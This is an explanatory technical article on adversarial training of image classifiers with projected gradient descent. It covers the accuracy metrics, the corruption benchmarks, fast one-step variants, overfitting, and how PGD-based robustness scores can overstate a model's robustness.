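# Adversarial training with projected gradient descent, and what it costs on clean and corrupted images

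## Worst-case changes, common corruptions and how each is scored

Adversarial training teaches an image classifier to withstand small changes made to a picture to fool it. During training, an algorithm alters each picture, within a fixed limit, so that the classifier is likely to get it wrong, and the classifier then learns from the altered picture. The algorithm is usually projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that makes the classifier do worse. Classifiers trained this way are harder to fool. They also behave differently on pictures that nobody has tampered with, both ordinary photographs and photographs spoilt by noise, blur, fog or compression, and researchers have disagreed about how much of that difference is a disadvantage. Much of the evidence consists of scores with similar names but different definitions, so the definitions come before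 the results.

### Classifiers, gradients and adversarial examples

An image classifier takes a picture as a long list of numbers and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list, such as frog, ship and truck. Its prediction is the class with the highest probability, and its confidence is that probability. The classifiers discussed here are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training needs a measure of how wrong the network is on a given picture, called the loss. This is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct class. The loss is 0.11 when that probability is 90% and 2.30 when it is 10%.

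The gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss changes as each adjustable number changes. Ordinary training computes the gradient with respect to the weights and adjusts them to reduce the loss. Anyone who has the weights can also hold them fixed, compute the gradient with respect to the pixels, and change the image in small steps that increase the loss until the prediction is wrong.

The altered image is called an adversarial example, a term from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). That paper reported that an imperceptible but carefully chosen change to a test image could change a network's prediction arbitrarily, and that the altered images were often hard for other networks too, even those with a different design or training data. The definition has hardly changed since. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes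 an adversarial example as a natural-looking input, very close to a real one, that makes the network give the wrong output. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a large image classifier of the time, by shifting each input value by no more than the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record.

Robustness tests normally assume a "white-box" attacker, who knows everything about the model, including its weights. Real attackers may know less, but the assumption is still sensible because a defence that depends on secret weights fails once they leak.

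### Norm balls, and what 8/255 means

A claim that a classifier resists small changes needs a definition of small. Write *x* for the original picture, *δ* for the change, and *x* + *δ* for the result. Two measures of the size of *δ* dominate the literature:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|,\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\delta_i^2}.$$

The ℓ∞ norm of a change *δ* is the largest amount by which it alters any one pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm is its Euclidean length. For either norm, the ball of radius ε around an image *x* is the set of all images *x* + *δ* where the norm of *δ* is at most ε. The attacker may choose any image in this ball.

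Most image files store each colour value in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers usually rescale these values to run from 0 to 1, so one level becomes 1/255. An ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each red, green and blue value by up to eight levels, about 3% of the full range. A red value of 120, for example, can become anything from 112 to 128. The limit applies to each value separately, so the attacker can change every value in the image by the full eight levels at once.

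An ℓ2 radius limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, taken across all the values in the image. A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 × 3). With an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, the attacker can move every value by about 2.3 levels, or move a single value by 127 and leave the rest unchanged.

The usual radii are conventions. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard of robust classifiers that uses an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 and an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 for small images, and an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 for large ones. Croce and colleagues took these values from earlier work, on the grounds that no change of that size should alter what the image shows. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), the leaderboard was still the most widely used standard benchmark of its kind in mid-2026. However, norm balls leave out many changes that no person would say made a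 different picture, since rotating a photograph slightly or shifting it sideways by a pixel can move it far outside the ball. Croce and colleagues therefore describe robustness to small norm-bounded changes as necessary but not sufficient.

### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Nearly all the numbers come from three collections of labelled photographs. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes. CIFAR-100 has the same number and size of images but 100 classes, which makes it harder. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, and its 50,000 validation images serve as the test set. Researchers commonly shrink ImageNet images to 224 by 224 pixels.

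Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Clean error is the remainder. Robust accuracy is stricter. For a model *f*, test images $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$, and a set Δ of allowed changes,

$$\text{robust accuracy}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb 1\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\ \text{for every}\ \delta\in\Delta\big].$$

𝟙 is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. An image counts as misclassified if any change in the ball makes the model classify it wrongly. The ball includes the unchanged image, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.

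Computing robust accuracy exactly over a norm ball is NP-hard even for a network with one layer, so it is impractical for networks of useful size. Researchers instead run an attack and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. An attack can miss adversarial examples, but any it finds are real, so the measured accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure, and a weak attack overstates the model's robustness. A robust accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without the name of the attack and the radius.

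The baseline is a model given only standard training, with random cropping and left-right flipping of the training images. Cropping and flipping are mild forms of data augmentation, which means training on transformed copies of images so that the model learns to ignore the transformation. More elaborate methods paste, mix or distort images at random. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that augmentation normally uses transformations expected in the test set, whereas adversarial training uses inputs that are unlikely to occur naturally but expose flaws in the model.

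### Common corruptions and gradual changes

Most damage to photographs has no attacker behind it. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built the test sets that most later work uses for this kind of damage. Their ImageNet-C applies 15 corruptions to the ImageNet validation images:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
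- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom blur
- weather and light: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each of the 15 corruptions comes at five severities, so every photograph has 75 corrupted versions. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C apply the same corruptions to the smaller CIFAR test sets. The protocol discourages training on these 15 corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to test models on corruptions they haven't been trained on. Four others (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) are available for tuning. The score is an average over corruption types and severities, whereas robust accuracy measures the worst case.

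A second set, ImageNet-P, tests how steadily a classifier gives the same answer as a picture changes slightly. It turns each photograph into sequences of more than 30 frames, each showing one of ten gradual changes, such as the picture sliding by a pixel per frame, tilting, brightening or gathering snow. CIFAR-10-P is the counterpart for small images. The classifiers of 2019 were not very steady. ResNet-18, a standard network of moderate size, switched its answer between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time when a picture gradually changed in scale.

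### The formulas, with small examples

**Corruption error.** Let $E_{s,c}$ be the model's error rate on corruption *c* at severity *s*. Some corruptions are much harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by the errors of AlexNet, a network from 2012 that serves only as a yardstick:

$$\mathrm{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}},\qquad \mathrm{mCE}=\frac1{15}\sum_{c}\mathrm{CE}_c.$$

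Suppose a model gets 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70% of foggy images wrong at the five severities, an average of 50%. AlexNet's average on fog is 81.9%, so the model's corruption error for fog is 50 / 81.9, or about 61%. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of 15 such ratios, and lower is better.

A lower mCE does not necessarily mean that a model handles corruption better, since a model that is more accurate on clean images is usually more accurate on corrupted ones too. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also computed a relative mCE, which subtracts each network's clean error before dividing. Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, a widely used later network, clean error fell from 43.5% to 23.9% and mCE from 100% to 76.7%, but relative mCE rose from 100% to 105%. ResNet-50 made fewer mistakes overall, but corruption increased its error by about as much as AlexNet's. Relative mCE has a weakness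 too, because a model that gives every image the same answer loses no accuracy under corruption and so gets a perfect score of zero.

**Flip rate.** A flip is a pair of neighbouring frames that get different predictions. A sequence of *n* frames has *n* − 1 neighbouring pairs. If a model makes $k_i$ flips in sequence *i*, its flip probability for a type of change *p*, over *m* such sequences, is the total number of flips divided by the total number of pairs:

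$$\mathrm{FP}_p=\frac{k_1+k_2+\dots+k_m}{m\,(n-1)}.$$

Noise does not build up from one frame to the next, so noisy frames are compared with the clean first frame. The flip rate is the flip probability divided by AlexNet's, and the mean flip rate (mFR) is the average flip rate over the ten types of change.

For example, a model might classify two tilting sequences of 11 frames each. It answers "frog" for the first seven frames of the first sequence and "toad" for the last four, then answers "ship" throughout the second. That is one flip in 20 comparisons, or 5%. Dividing by AlexNet's flip probability for tilting, 7.05%, gives a flip rate of about 71%. The calculation doesn't use the correct labels, so the score would be the same if the second sequence showed a truck.

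**Calibration error.** A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its success. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the example of 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should turn out to be right. To measure the mismatch, one sorts *n* predictions into bins $B_1,\dots,B_M$ by confidence and compares the accuracy in each bin with the average confidence there. Two summaries are common, the expected calibration error (ECE) and the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error:

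$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{M}\frac{|B_b|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_b)-\mathrm{conf}(B_b)\big|,$$

$$\mathrm{RMS}=\sqrt{\sum_{b=1}^{M}\frac{|B_b|}{n}\,\big(\mathrm{acc}(B_b)-\mathrm{conf}(B_b)\big)^2}.$$

Say a model makes 1,000 predictions. On 600 of them, its average confidence is 95% and it is right 90% of the time. On the other 400, its average confidence is 70% and it is right 50% of the time. The gaps are 5 and 20 points, so ECE is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 20 = 11 points. The RMS error is √(0.6 × 25 + 0.4 × 400), or about 13.2 points. It is higher than ECE because squaring gives the larger gap more weight.

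Both scores ignore the sign of the gap. If the model had been right 100% and 90% of the time in the two groups, it would have been underconfident instead of overconfident, but both scores would have been the same. A well-calibrated model can also be inaccurate. For example, a model that guesses at random among ten classes with 10% confidence is almost perfectly calibrated.

The bins also differ between papers. ECE normally uses equal-width bins, often 15. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019), a paper on an augmentation method, computed the RMS error with bins of 100 predictions each. An ECE from one paper can't be compared with an RMS error from another.

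### The same name for two different scores

Scores on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P are ratios to AlexNet. Scores on the CIFAR versions are raw percentages, since, as Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, explain, CIFAR-10 has no standard AlexNet to divide by. They report plain average accuracy on corrupted images. The *AugMix* paper reports plain average error on the CIFAR sets, and keeps the name "mean flip probability" (mFP) for the raw flip figure. (Its printed formula for the CIFAR corruption error adds up the five severities without dividing by five, but the percentages it reports are averages.)

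Other papers use the name "mFR" for both measures. *PixMix* (Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues, 2021), which introduces another augmentation method, lists an "mFR" of 10.7 for a baseline model on CIFAR-100 and 58.0 for another on ImageNet. These numbers aren't directly comparable, because the first is the raw share of flips and the second is that share as a percentage of AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich had reported the same 58.0% for their ResNet-50, and multiplying its ten flip rates by AlexNet's ten flip probabilities gives an average of about 7.9% actual flips, fewer than for the CIFAR-100 model.

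Corruption scores also need careful reading, because ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C results are reported on different scales. An mCE of 100% on ImageNet-C matches AlexNet, which gets 78.9% of the images wrong on average. ResNet-50's mCE of 76.7% therefore means that it gets roughly 61% of the corrupted images wrong. A CIFAR-10-C figure of 27% means that the model gets 27% of the images wrong.

### How far apart the two kinds of change are

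Common corruptions usually change an image much more than adversarial attacks do. Kireev and colleagues measured the average ℓ2 distance between clean CIFAR-10 images and their corrupted versions for all 75 combinations of type and severity. The averages ranged from 0.43, for the mildest defocus blur, to 12.95, for the strongest change in brightness. Their mean is 5.06, about ten times the usual ℓ2 radius of 0.5. With an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, an attacker who changes all 3,072 values by the full eight levels moves the image an ℓ2 distance of 1.74. The average distance for corrupted images exceeds that in 69 of the 75 cases.

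Distance is a poor predictor of how much accuracy a corruption removes, though. Fog and brightness move CIFAR-10 images by similar amounts, but Kireev and colleagues found that fog lowers accuracy far more. With elastic distortion, the distance even falls from 7.37 to 4.76 as the severity rises.

The direction of a change also matters, as a simple example from Goodfellow and colleagues shows. In it, a classifier multiplies each of *n* pixel values by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. An attacker who shifts every value by ε in the direction that raises the score will raise it by ε × *m* × *n* in total, where *m* is the average size of a weight. For a CIFAR image and a radius of 8/255, that is about 96*m*. If each value instead moves up or down at random by the same eight levels, most of the shifts cancel, and the score typically moves by only 1.7*m* when the weights are all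 of similar size. The attacker's change moves the score about 55 times as far as the random one, although both changes are the same size. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the reasoning to carry over.

Common corruptions change an image much more than adversarial changes do and aren't aimed at a particular model, so training against adversarial changes may not prepare a network for them. Kireev and colleagues doubt that it does because corrupted images are so far from the originals. Results from 2019 had nevertheless suggested that it might help. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested a network that others had fine-tuned with adversarial logit pairing, a defence against small ℓ∞ changes that attackers had already broken. On gradually changing images, the network's flip probability was 41% lower in relative terms, with improvements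 for noise, blur, weather and digital changes.

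## How adversarial training with projected gradient descent works

Many defences besides adversarial logit pairing failed when researchers attacked them harder, but training against projected gradient descent has held up better. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gave the method its standard form, and a lot of later work on robust classifiers uses or modifies it.

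### The min-max objective

Adversarial training replaces the ordinary loss on each training image with the highest loss that an attacker could cause there. Write θ for the weights, *y* for the correct label and *L* for the loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

The inner problem in the formula holds the weights fixed and looks for the allowed change *δ* that most raises the loss on one image. The outer problem adjusts the weights to minimize the average of these worst losses, where 𝔼 stands for the average. If the worst loss on an image is below 0.69, the model gives the correct class more than half of the probability under every allowed change, so none of them can make it misclassify that image.

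The objective has no separate term for clean images. The clean loss can't exceed the worst loss, but lowering the clean loss doesn't improve the objective if the worst loss stays the same.

The maximum is also taken inside the average, so each image needs its own search, and the result goes out of date whenever the weights change. An exact search is as impractical here as it is for measuring robust accuracy, so training uses an attack that quickly finds a good approximation.

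### From one step to several

The simplest such attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. It treats the loss as linear near the image. If $g_i$ is the gradient with respect to pixel value *i*, then

$$L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\approx L(\theta,x,y)+\sum_i g_i\,\delta_i .$$

As with the linear classifier described earlier, the sum is largest when every value moves the full distance ε in the direction that raises it:

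$$\delta_{\text{FGSM}}=\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(g).$$

This is the exact answer if the gradient is the same everywhere in the ball. In a real network the gradient changes from point to point, so a single long step can miss the point where the loss is highest.

PGD takes shorter steps and computes the gradient again after each one. It starts from a random point in the ball and repeats

$$\delta^{t+1}=\operatorname{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}\Big(\delta^{t}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_{\delta}L(\theta,x+\delta^{t},y)\Big),$$

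where α is the step size. The clipping is the "projection" in the name: it returns any value that has left the allowed range to the nearest edge. A second clip keeps the pixels between 0 and 255. For an ℓ2 ball, the projection instead shrinks the whole change until its length is ε. The attack climbs the loss, despite the word "descent", which comes from describing the same procedure as descent on the negative of the loss.

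For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a radius of 8 levels and seven steps of 2 levels each. Suppose two pixel values, A and B, are originally 120 and 200. The random start moves A by +3 and B by −7, and the gradient then has the signs shown here.

| Step | Sign for A | A before clipping | A after clipping | Sign for B | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | +3 | | −7 |
| 1 | + | +5 | +5 | + | −5 |
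| 2 | + | +7 | +7 | + | −3 |
| 3 | + | +9 | +8 | + | −1 |
| 4 | + | +10 | +8 | + | +1 |
| 5 | − | +6 | +6 | + | +3 |
| 6 | + | +8 | +8 | + | +5 |
| 7 | + | +10 | +8 | + | +7 |

A ends at 128, on the edge of its range, after briefly turning back when its gradient changed sign. B ends at 207, one level short of the edge, although its gradient pointed upwards throughout. Seven steps of 2 cover 14 levels, but the range from −8 to +8 is 16 levels wide, so a value that starts below −6 can't reach +8. With a uniform random start and gradients that never changed sign, one value in eight would stop short, by one level on average. That is about 384 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR image. The loss in attack strength is probably small, and the ten-step version common in later papers avoids this problem because it covers 20 levels.

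The full training loop, with *K* steps per attack and a learning rate η, is:

```
for each pass through the training set:
    for each batch of images x with labels y:
        δ ← random values between −ε and +ε
        repeat K times:
            g ← gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to δ
            δ ← δ + α · sign(g)
            clip δ to the range −ε to +ε
            clip x + δ to the valid pixel range
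        h ← gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to θ
        θ ← θ − η · h
```

The weight update uses only the altered images. Mądry and colleagues consider one random start per image enough, because each image gets a new start on the next pass.

### Why the loop can treat the attack as fixed

The last two lines of the loop treat *δ* as a constant. In fact the worst change depends on the weights, and it moves when they move. A theorem that John Danskin published in 1967 explains why the update can often ignore this. Let φ(θ) be the maximum of a function *g*(θ, *δ*) over all allowed *δ*. If the gradient of *g* with respect to θ is continuous and a single point *δ*\* attains the maximum, then

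$$\nabla\varphi(\theta)=\nabla_{\theta}\,g(\theta,\delta^{*}).$$

For example, let *g* = 2θ*δ* − *δ*², with θ and *δ* both between −1 and 1. *g* is largest when *δ* = θ, so its maximum is φ(θ) = θ², which has a slope of 2θ. Differentiating *g* with respect to θ while holding *δ* fixed gives 2*δ*, which also equals 2θ when *δ* = θ. The two slopes agree because *g* is flat in *δ* at its maximum, so a small shift in *δ* barely changes *g*.

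Neural networks break the theorem's assumptions. Most contain units with a kink, such as the ReLU, which outputs zero for any negative input, so the gradient is not continuous. Mądry and colleagues reply that training will practically never land exactly on a kink. The theorem also assumes a global maximum, but PGD finds only a local one. They argue that the update still lowers the loss on the adversarial example PGD found, which is progress even if another example has a higher loss.

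When several changes tie for the highest loss, a step based on the gradient at one of them may not lower the worst loss. Mądry and colleagues state that it does, but their proof shows only that a step in the opposite direction raises it. For example, suppose two changes cause losses of 1 + θ and 1 − θ. They tie at θ = 0, and because the worst loss is 1 + |θ|, a step in either direction raises it. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) notes more generally that an update computed at the exact worst-case example can increase the robust loss, because a different example may cause an even higher loss under the new weights.

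The theorem therefore motivates the method but does not guarantee that it works. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) takes the same view and relies on the good results of adversarial training in practice. Mądry and colleagues saw such evidence in their own runs, where the loss on adversarial training images fell steadily.

### The experiments of 2017

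If PGD often stopped at poor local maxima, the model would be training against weak attacks. To check, Mądry and colleagues took a few test images and ran PGD on each from 100,000 random starting points. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, on both standard and adversarially trained networks. The end points were about as far apart as two random points in the ball. So an image seems to have many adversarial examples of similar strength, and a single run of PGD will usually find one of them. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, but conceded that isolated points with much higher loss might exist.

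They also varied the size of the network. On MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, their smallest networks learned to classify the digits under standard training but assigned every image the same label when trained against PGD. On CIFAR-10, they compared a simple residual network with a version whose layers were ten times wider. All attacks in the following table use a radius of 8/255.

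| Network | Training images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Unaltered | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Simple | FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| Simple | PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| Wide | Unaltered | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Wide | FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Wide | PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

Training against PGD lowered clean accuracy by 13.3 points in the simple network and 7.9 points in the wide one. The wide network was only 2.1 points more accurate under attack, so in this experiment the main benefit of extra width was a smaller drop in clean accuracy. Two networks are too few to establish a rule, but they show that the drop depends on the network as well as the training method.

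The loss of clean accuracy also depends on the images. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues allowed each pixel to change by 30% of the full range, yet clean accuracy fell only from 99.2% to 98.8%, and accuracy under their strongest attack was 89.3%. The first layer of the trained network had become a set of simple thresholds that remove changes to dark pixels, but no defence this simple is available for photographs.

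The networks trained on FGSM images classified such images accurately but failed completely on PGD images. The wide network was more accurate on FGSM images than on clean ones. Mądry and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of changes that FGSM produces, which a network can learn to recognise.

### What the attack costs in training time

Computing a gradient takes one forward pass through the network, to get the loss, and one backward pass. Standard training needs one such pair of passes per weight update. Training against *K*-step PGD needs *K* pairs for the attack and one for the weight update, so the original seven-step version needs 8 pairs and a ten-step version needs 11.

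Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, ran the original CIFAR-10 code on a single graphics card of the time and put its training time at about 83 hours. Not all of that time was due to the attack, since they ran seven-step training in 69 minutes with a different network, lower-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises once and then falls. The trained network had 82.5% clean accuracy and 50.7% accuracy under a PGD attack with 50 steps and ten restarts. The method still takes a lot of computation for larger models. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, estimated that adapting an already trained network of 85 million weights to CIFAR-10 takes 4.9 hours on one recent card.

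Training can be made faster by computing the gradients for both the pixels and the weights in a single forward and backward pass. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) trains on each batch several times in a row, using these gradients to update both *δ* and the weights each time. It makes proportionally fewer passes through the training set to keep the total computation the same. Going from two repeats to eight lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.5% to 86.0% and raised accuracy under PGD from about 33% to about 46%. Training took about 13 hours in both cases.

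Wong and colleagues returned to FGSM, which needs two pairs of forward and backward passes per update, and started it from a random point in the ball. With a step of 10 levels, 12 minutes of training produced a model with 83.8% accuracy on clean images and 46.1% under PGD. A shorter run reached 45% under PGD in six minutes. They concluded that one-step training was as effective as PGD training. This is true compared with the 2017 model's 45.8%, but their own seven-step model, trained with the same schedule improvements, scored 4.6 points higher under PGD.

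### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training can also fail through what Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting, in which a fairly robust model loses all its robustness to PGD within an epoch or two (an epoch is one pass through the training set). Without the random start, their model had 85.2% clean accuracy and 0.0% accuracy under PGD. With the random start but a step of 16 levels, the figures were 86.1% and 0.0%.

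Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, followed one such collapse on CIFAR-10. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. They also measured the cosine of the angle between the gradient at each image and the gradient at a random point nearby, which is 1 if the loss is linear in the ball and close to 0 if the two directions are unrelated. This cosine fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. The loss had become so curved around each image that the single FGSM step no longer led to the worst point, but training continued to use that step as its attack.

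A very small network can fail in the same way. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained one with a single layer of four filters, and after the collapse one filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified noise. When they set that filter to zero, the cosine recovered from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not trace the collapse to particular filters in deep networks.

Researchers disagreed about why a random start helps. Wong and colleagues thought it showed the network more varied changes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing every change from a ten-step PGD attack into a corner of the ball, where each value moves by exactly eight levels. The resulting models were about as robust as those trained with ordinary PGD, at 50.6% against 50.5%, so variety can't be essential. They argued instead that a random start helps because it makes the final change shorter on average, and the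 loss is closer to linear over short distances. When they stopped both versions of FGSM before any collapse, the one with a step of seven levels and no randomness did about as well as the one with a random start, at 45.4% against 45.6%.

This protection is limited. In their 30-epoch runs, random-start FGSM worked up to a radius of 9/255 and fell to 0% at 10/255. Longer training can also bring on the collapse. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), the random start delayed it from about epoch 20 to epoch 70 but did not prevent it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that "free" training and two-step PGD also collapse at larger radii. Their remedy, GradAlign, penalises the network when nearby gradients point in different directions. It prevented the collapse but made FGSM training about three times slower. Several other fixes followed, but according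 to *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024), they did not adequately explain the mechanism.

Clean accuracy doesn't reveal the collapse, since the collapsed models scored 85% to 86%. When Wong and colleagues trained with FGSM without a random start and stopped just before the collapse, their model reached only 71.1% accuracy on clean images and 38.9% under PGD. A comparison that uses one-step training can therefore understate or overstate how much adversarial training with PGD lowers clean accuracy.

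### Robust overfitting

Models trained against full PGD overfit more gradually. In standard training, more epochs rarely reduce accuracy on test images, but Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that they do reduce robust accuracy in adversarial training. They trained a wide network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and divided the learning rate by ten after epoch 100 and again after epoch 150. Robust test accuracy under ten-step PGD peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut, then declined to 48.6% by the end, even though the robust loss on the training images kept falling.

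Clean accuracy rose slightly, from 86.1% when robust accuracy peaked to 86.6% at the end of training. Someone who kept the final model would report a slightly smaller loss of clean accuracy but have a much less robust model. On ImageNet, both accuracies fell when Rice and colleagues continued training a published model at a radius of 4/255. Robust accuracy fell from 37.3% at its best to 14.5%, and clean accuracy from 63.0% to 49.5%, with large swings between epochs.

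Robust overfitting and catastrophic overfitting need different checks. An attack stronger than the one used in training reveals catastrophic overfitting on the training images. Robust overfitting appears only on test images, where the training attack is enough to reveal it. A model can avoid catastrophic overfitting and still have robust overfitting.

The best remedy Rice and colleagues found was early stopping. They set aside 1,000 training images, measured robust accuracy on them after each epoch, and kept the version that scored highest. For a smaller network, this gave 53.1% robust accuracy, against 53.3% for the version that did best on the test set. Training to the end with penalties on large weights, or with the augmentation methods cutout and mixup, did no better than early stopping. Combining early stopping with extra unlabelled images raised robust accuracy to 59.8%.

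Much of the apparent progress since 2017 also disappeared once plain PGD training used early stopping. Its accuracy reached 56.8%, compared with 55.0% under the same attack for TRADES, a method that balances clean and worst-case losses and had seemed a substantial improvement.

### Sensitive settings and the plain baseline

Training settings that papers often leave to an appendix can matter as much as the method. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021) compared the settings of 21 papers on CIFAR-10. The number of epochs ranged from 30 to 300 and the batch size from 32 to 256. The papers used three values for weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each update. Pang and colleagues then trained the same wide network with each value.

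| Weight decay | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 10-step PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.9% | 49.5% | 46.4% |
| 0.0002 | 86.1% | 52.1% | 48.7% |
| 0.0005 | 86.1% | 56.6% | 52.2% |

AutoAttack is a stronger, fixed set of attacks. Robust accuracy varied by about seven points under PGD and six under AutoAttack, while clean accuracy barely changed. Two papers that both say they use PGD training could therefore report the same loss of clean accuracy but very different gains in robustness.

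The setting for batch normalisation layers had the opposite effect. These layers, found in many networks, rescale signals using averages over a batch of images. During the attack, they can use averages from either the current batch or earlier ones. Using the stored averages from earlier batches raised clean accuracy from 86.1% to 87.4% and lowered accuracy under PGD by 0.6 points. A difference of about one point in clean accuracy between two methods may therefore come from a software setting.

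The default settings that Pang and colleagues took from Rice and colleagues are a reasonable plain baseline for CIFAR-10. They use cross-entropy loss on PGD images only, an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, ten steps of 2/255 from a random start, weight decay of 0.0005, and early stopping. With these settings, Pang and colleagues' ResNet-18 reached 82.5% accuracy on clean images, 53.6% under ten-step PGD and 48.5% under AutoAttack. The baseline does not include extra or synthetic training images.

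Recent papers keep the objective but not all of the settings. The 2026 baseline of Wang and colleagues has the same loss, radius and step size, but starts from networks already trained on ImageNet, runs for 40 epochs and uses a weight decay of 0.0001. That weight decay gave the lowest robust accuracy in the 2021 tests, although those tests trained a different kind of network from scratch. Adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of Wang and colleagues' largest standard image transformer, a network that processes a picture as a grid of patches, from 96.3% to 85.0%. The trained network's accuracy was 43.6% under 20-step PGD and 41.2% under AutoAttack. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) uses "adversarial training" to mean the "free" variant, so the name alone doesn't identify the recipe.

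## Testing a model with PGD, and when the test misleads

The transformer that Wang and colleagues trained has two robust accuracies because robust accuracy depends on the attack used to measure it. PGD is used to test models as well as to train them. A PGD score depends on the tester's choices, and PGD fails to find adversarial examples for some networks that are not robust.

### What a PGD score has to state

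The norm and the radius define which changes the attacker may make. The number of steps, the step size and the number of restarts determine how thoroughly the attack searches them. A restart repeats the attack from a new random point, and an image counts as an error if any run succeeds. Mądry and colleagues found that their MNIST network's accuracy fell from 93.2% with 40 steps and one start to 91.8% with 100 steps, 90.4% with 40 steps and 20 starts, and 89.3% with 100 steps and 20 starts. On CIFAR-10, increasing the number of steps from 7 to 20 lowered accuracy from 50.0% to 45.8%.

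The attacker's access to the network matters even more. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had 64.2% accuracy on adversarial examples made using a separately trained copy. Its accuracy rose to 86.0%, close to its clean accuracy, when the examples came from a network given only standard training.

A tester must also name the loss and state whether the attack is targeted. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer, while a targeted attack pushes the image towards one chosen wrong class. A single random target is harder to reach, so it makes a network look more robust, while trying several likely targets in turn makes it look less robust. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) compared an untargeted attack with a targeted version that tries the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. The targeted version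 gave lower accuracy in 35 of 36 comparisons on CIFAR and ImageNet networks, by as much as 12.5 points.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, ask for claims that others can test, such as 90% accuracy under ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.031 against an attacker with full white-box access. They reject artificial limits on the attacker's computing time, because a network is no more robust if an adversarial example takes ten seconds to find instead of one.

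### Why the score is only an upper bound

PGD visits only a few dozen or a few thousand points in each ball, so it can miss adversarial examples and overstate robustness. Adding more attacks can only bring the estimate down:

$$\text{true robust accuracy}\;\le\;\text{accuracy under all attacks combined}\;\le\;\text{accuracy under any one attack}.$$

The attacks' results have to be combined image by image. Suppose one attack fools a network on images 1 to 5 out of ten and another fools it on images 4 to 8. Accuracy is 50% under each attack alone, but the network classifies only images 9 and 10 correctly under both, so the combined accuracy is 20%.

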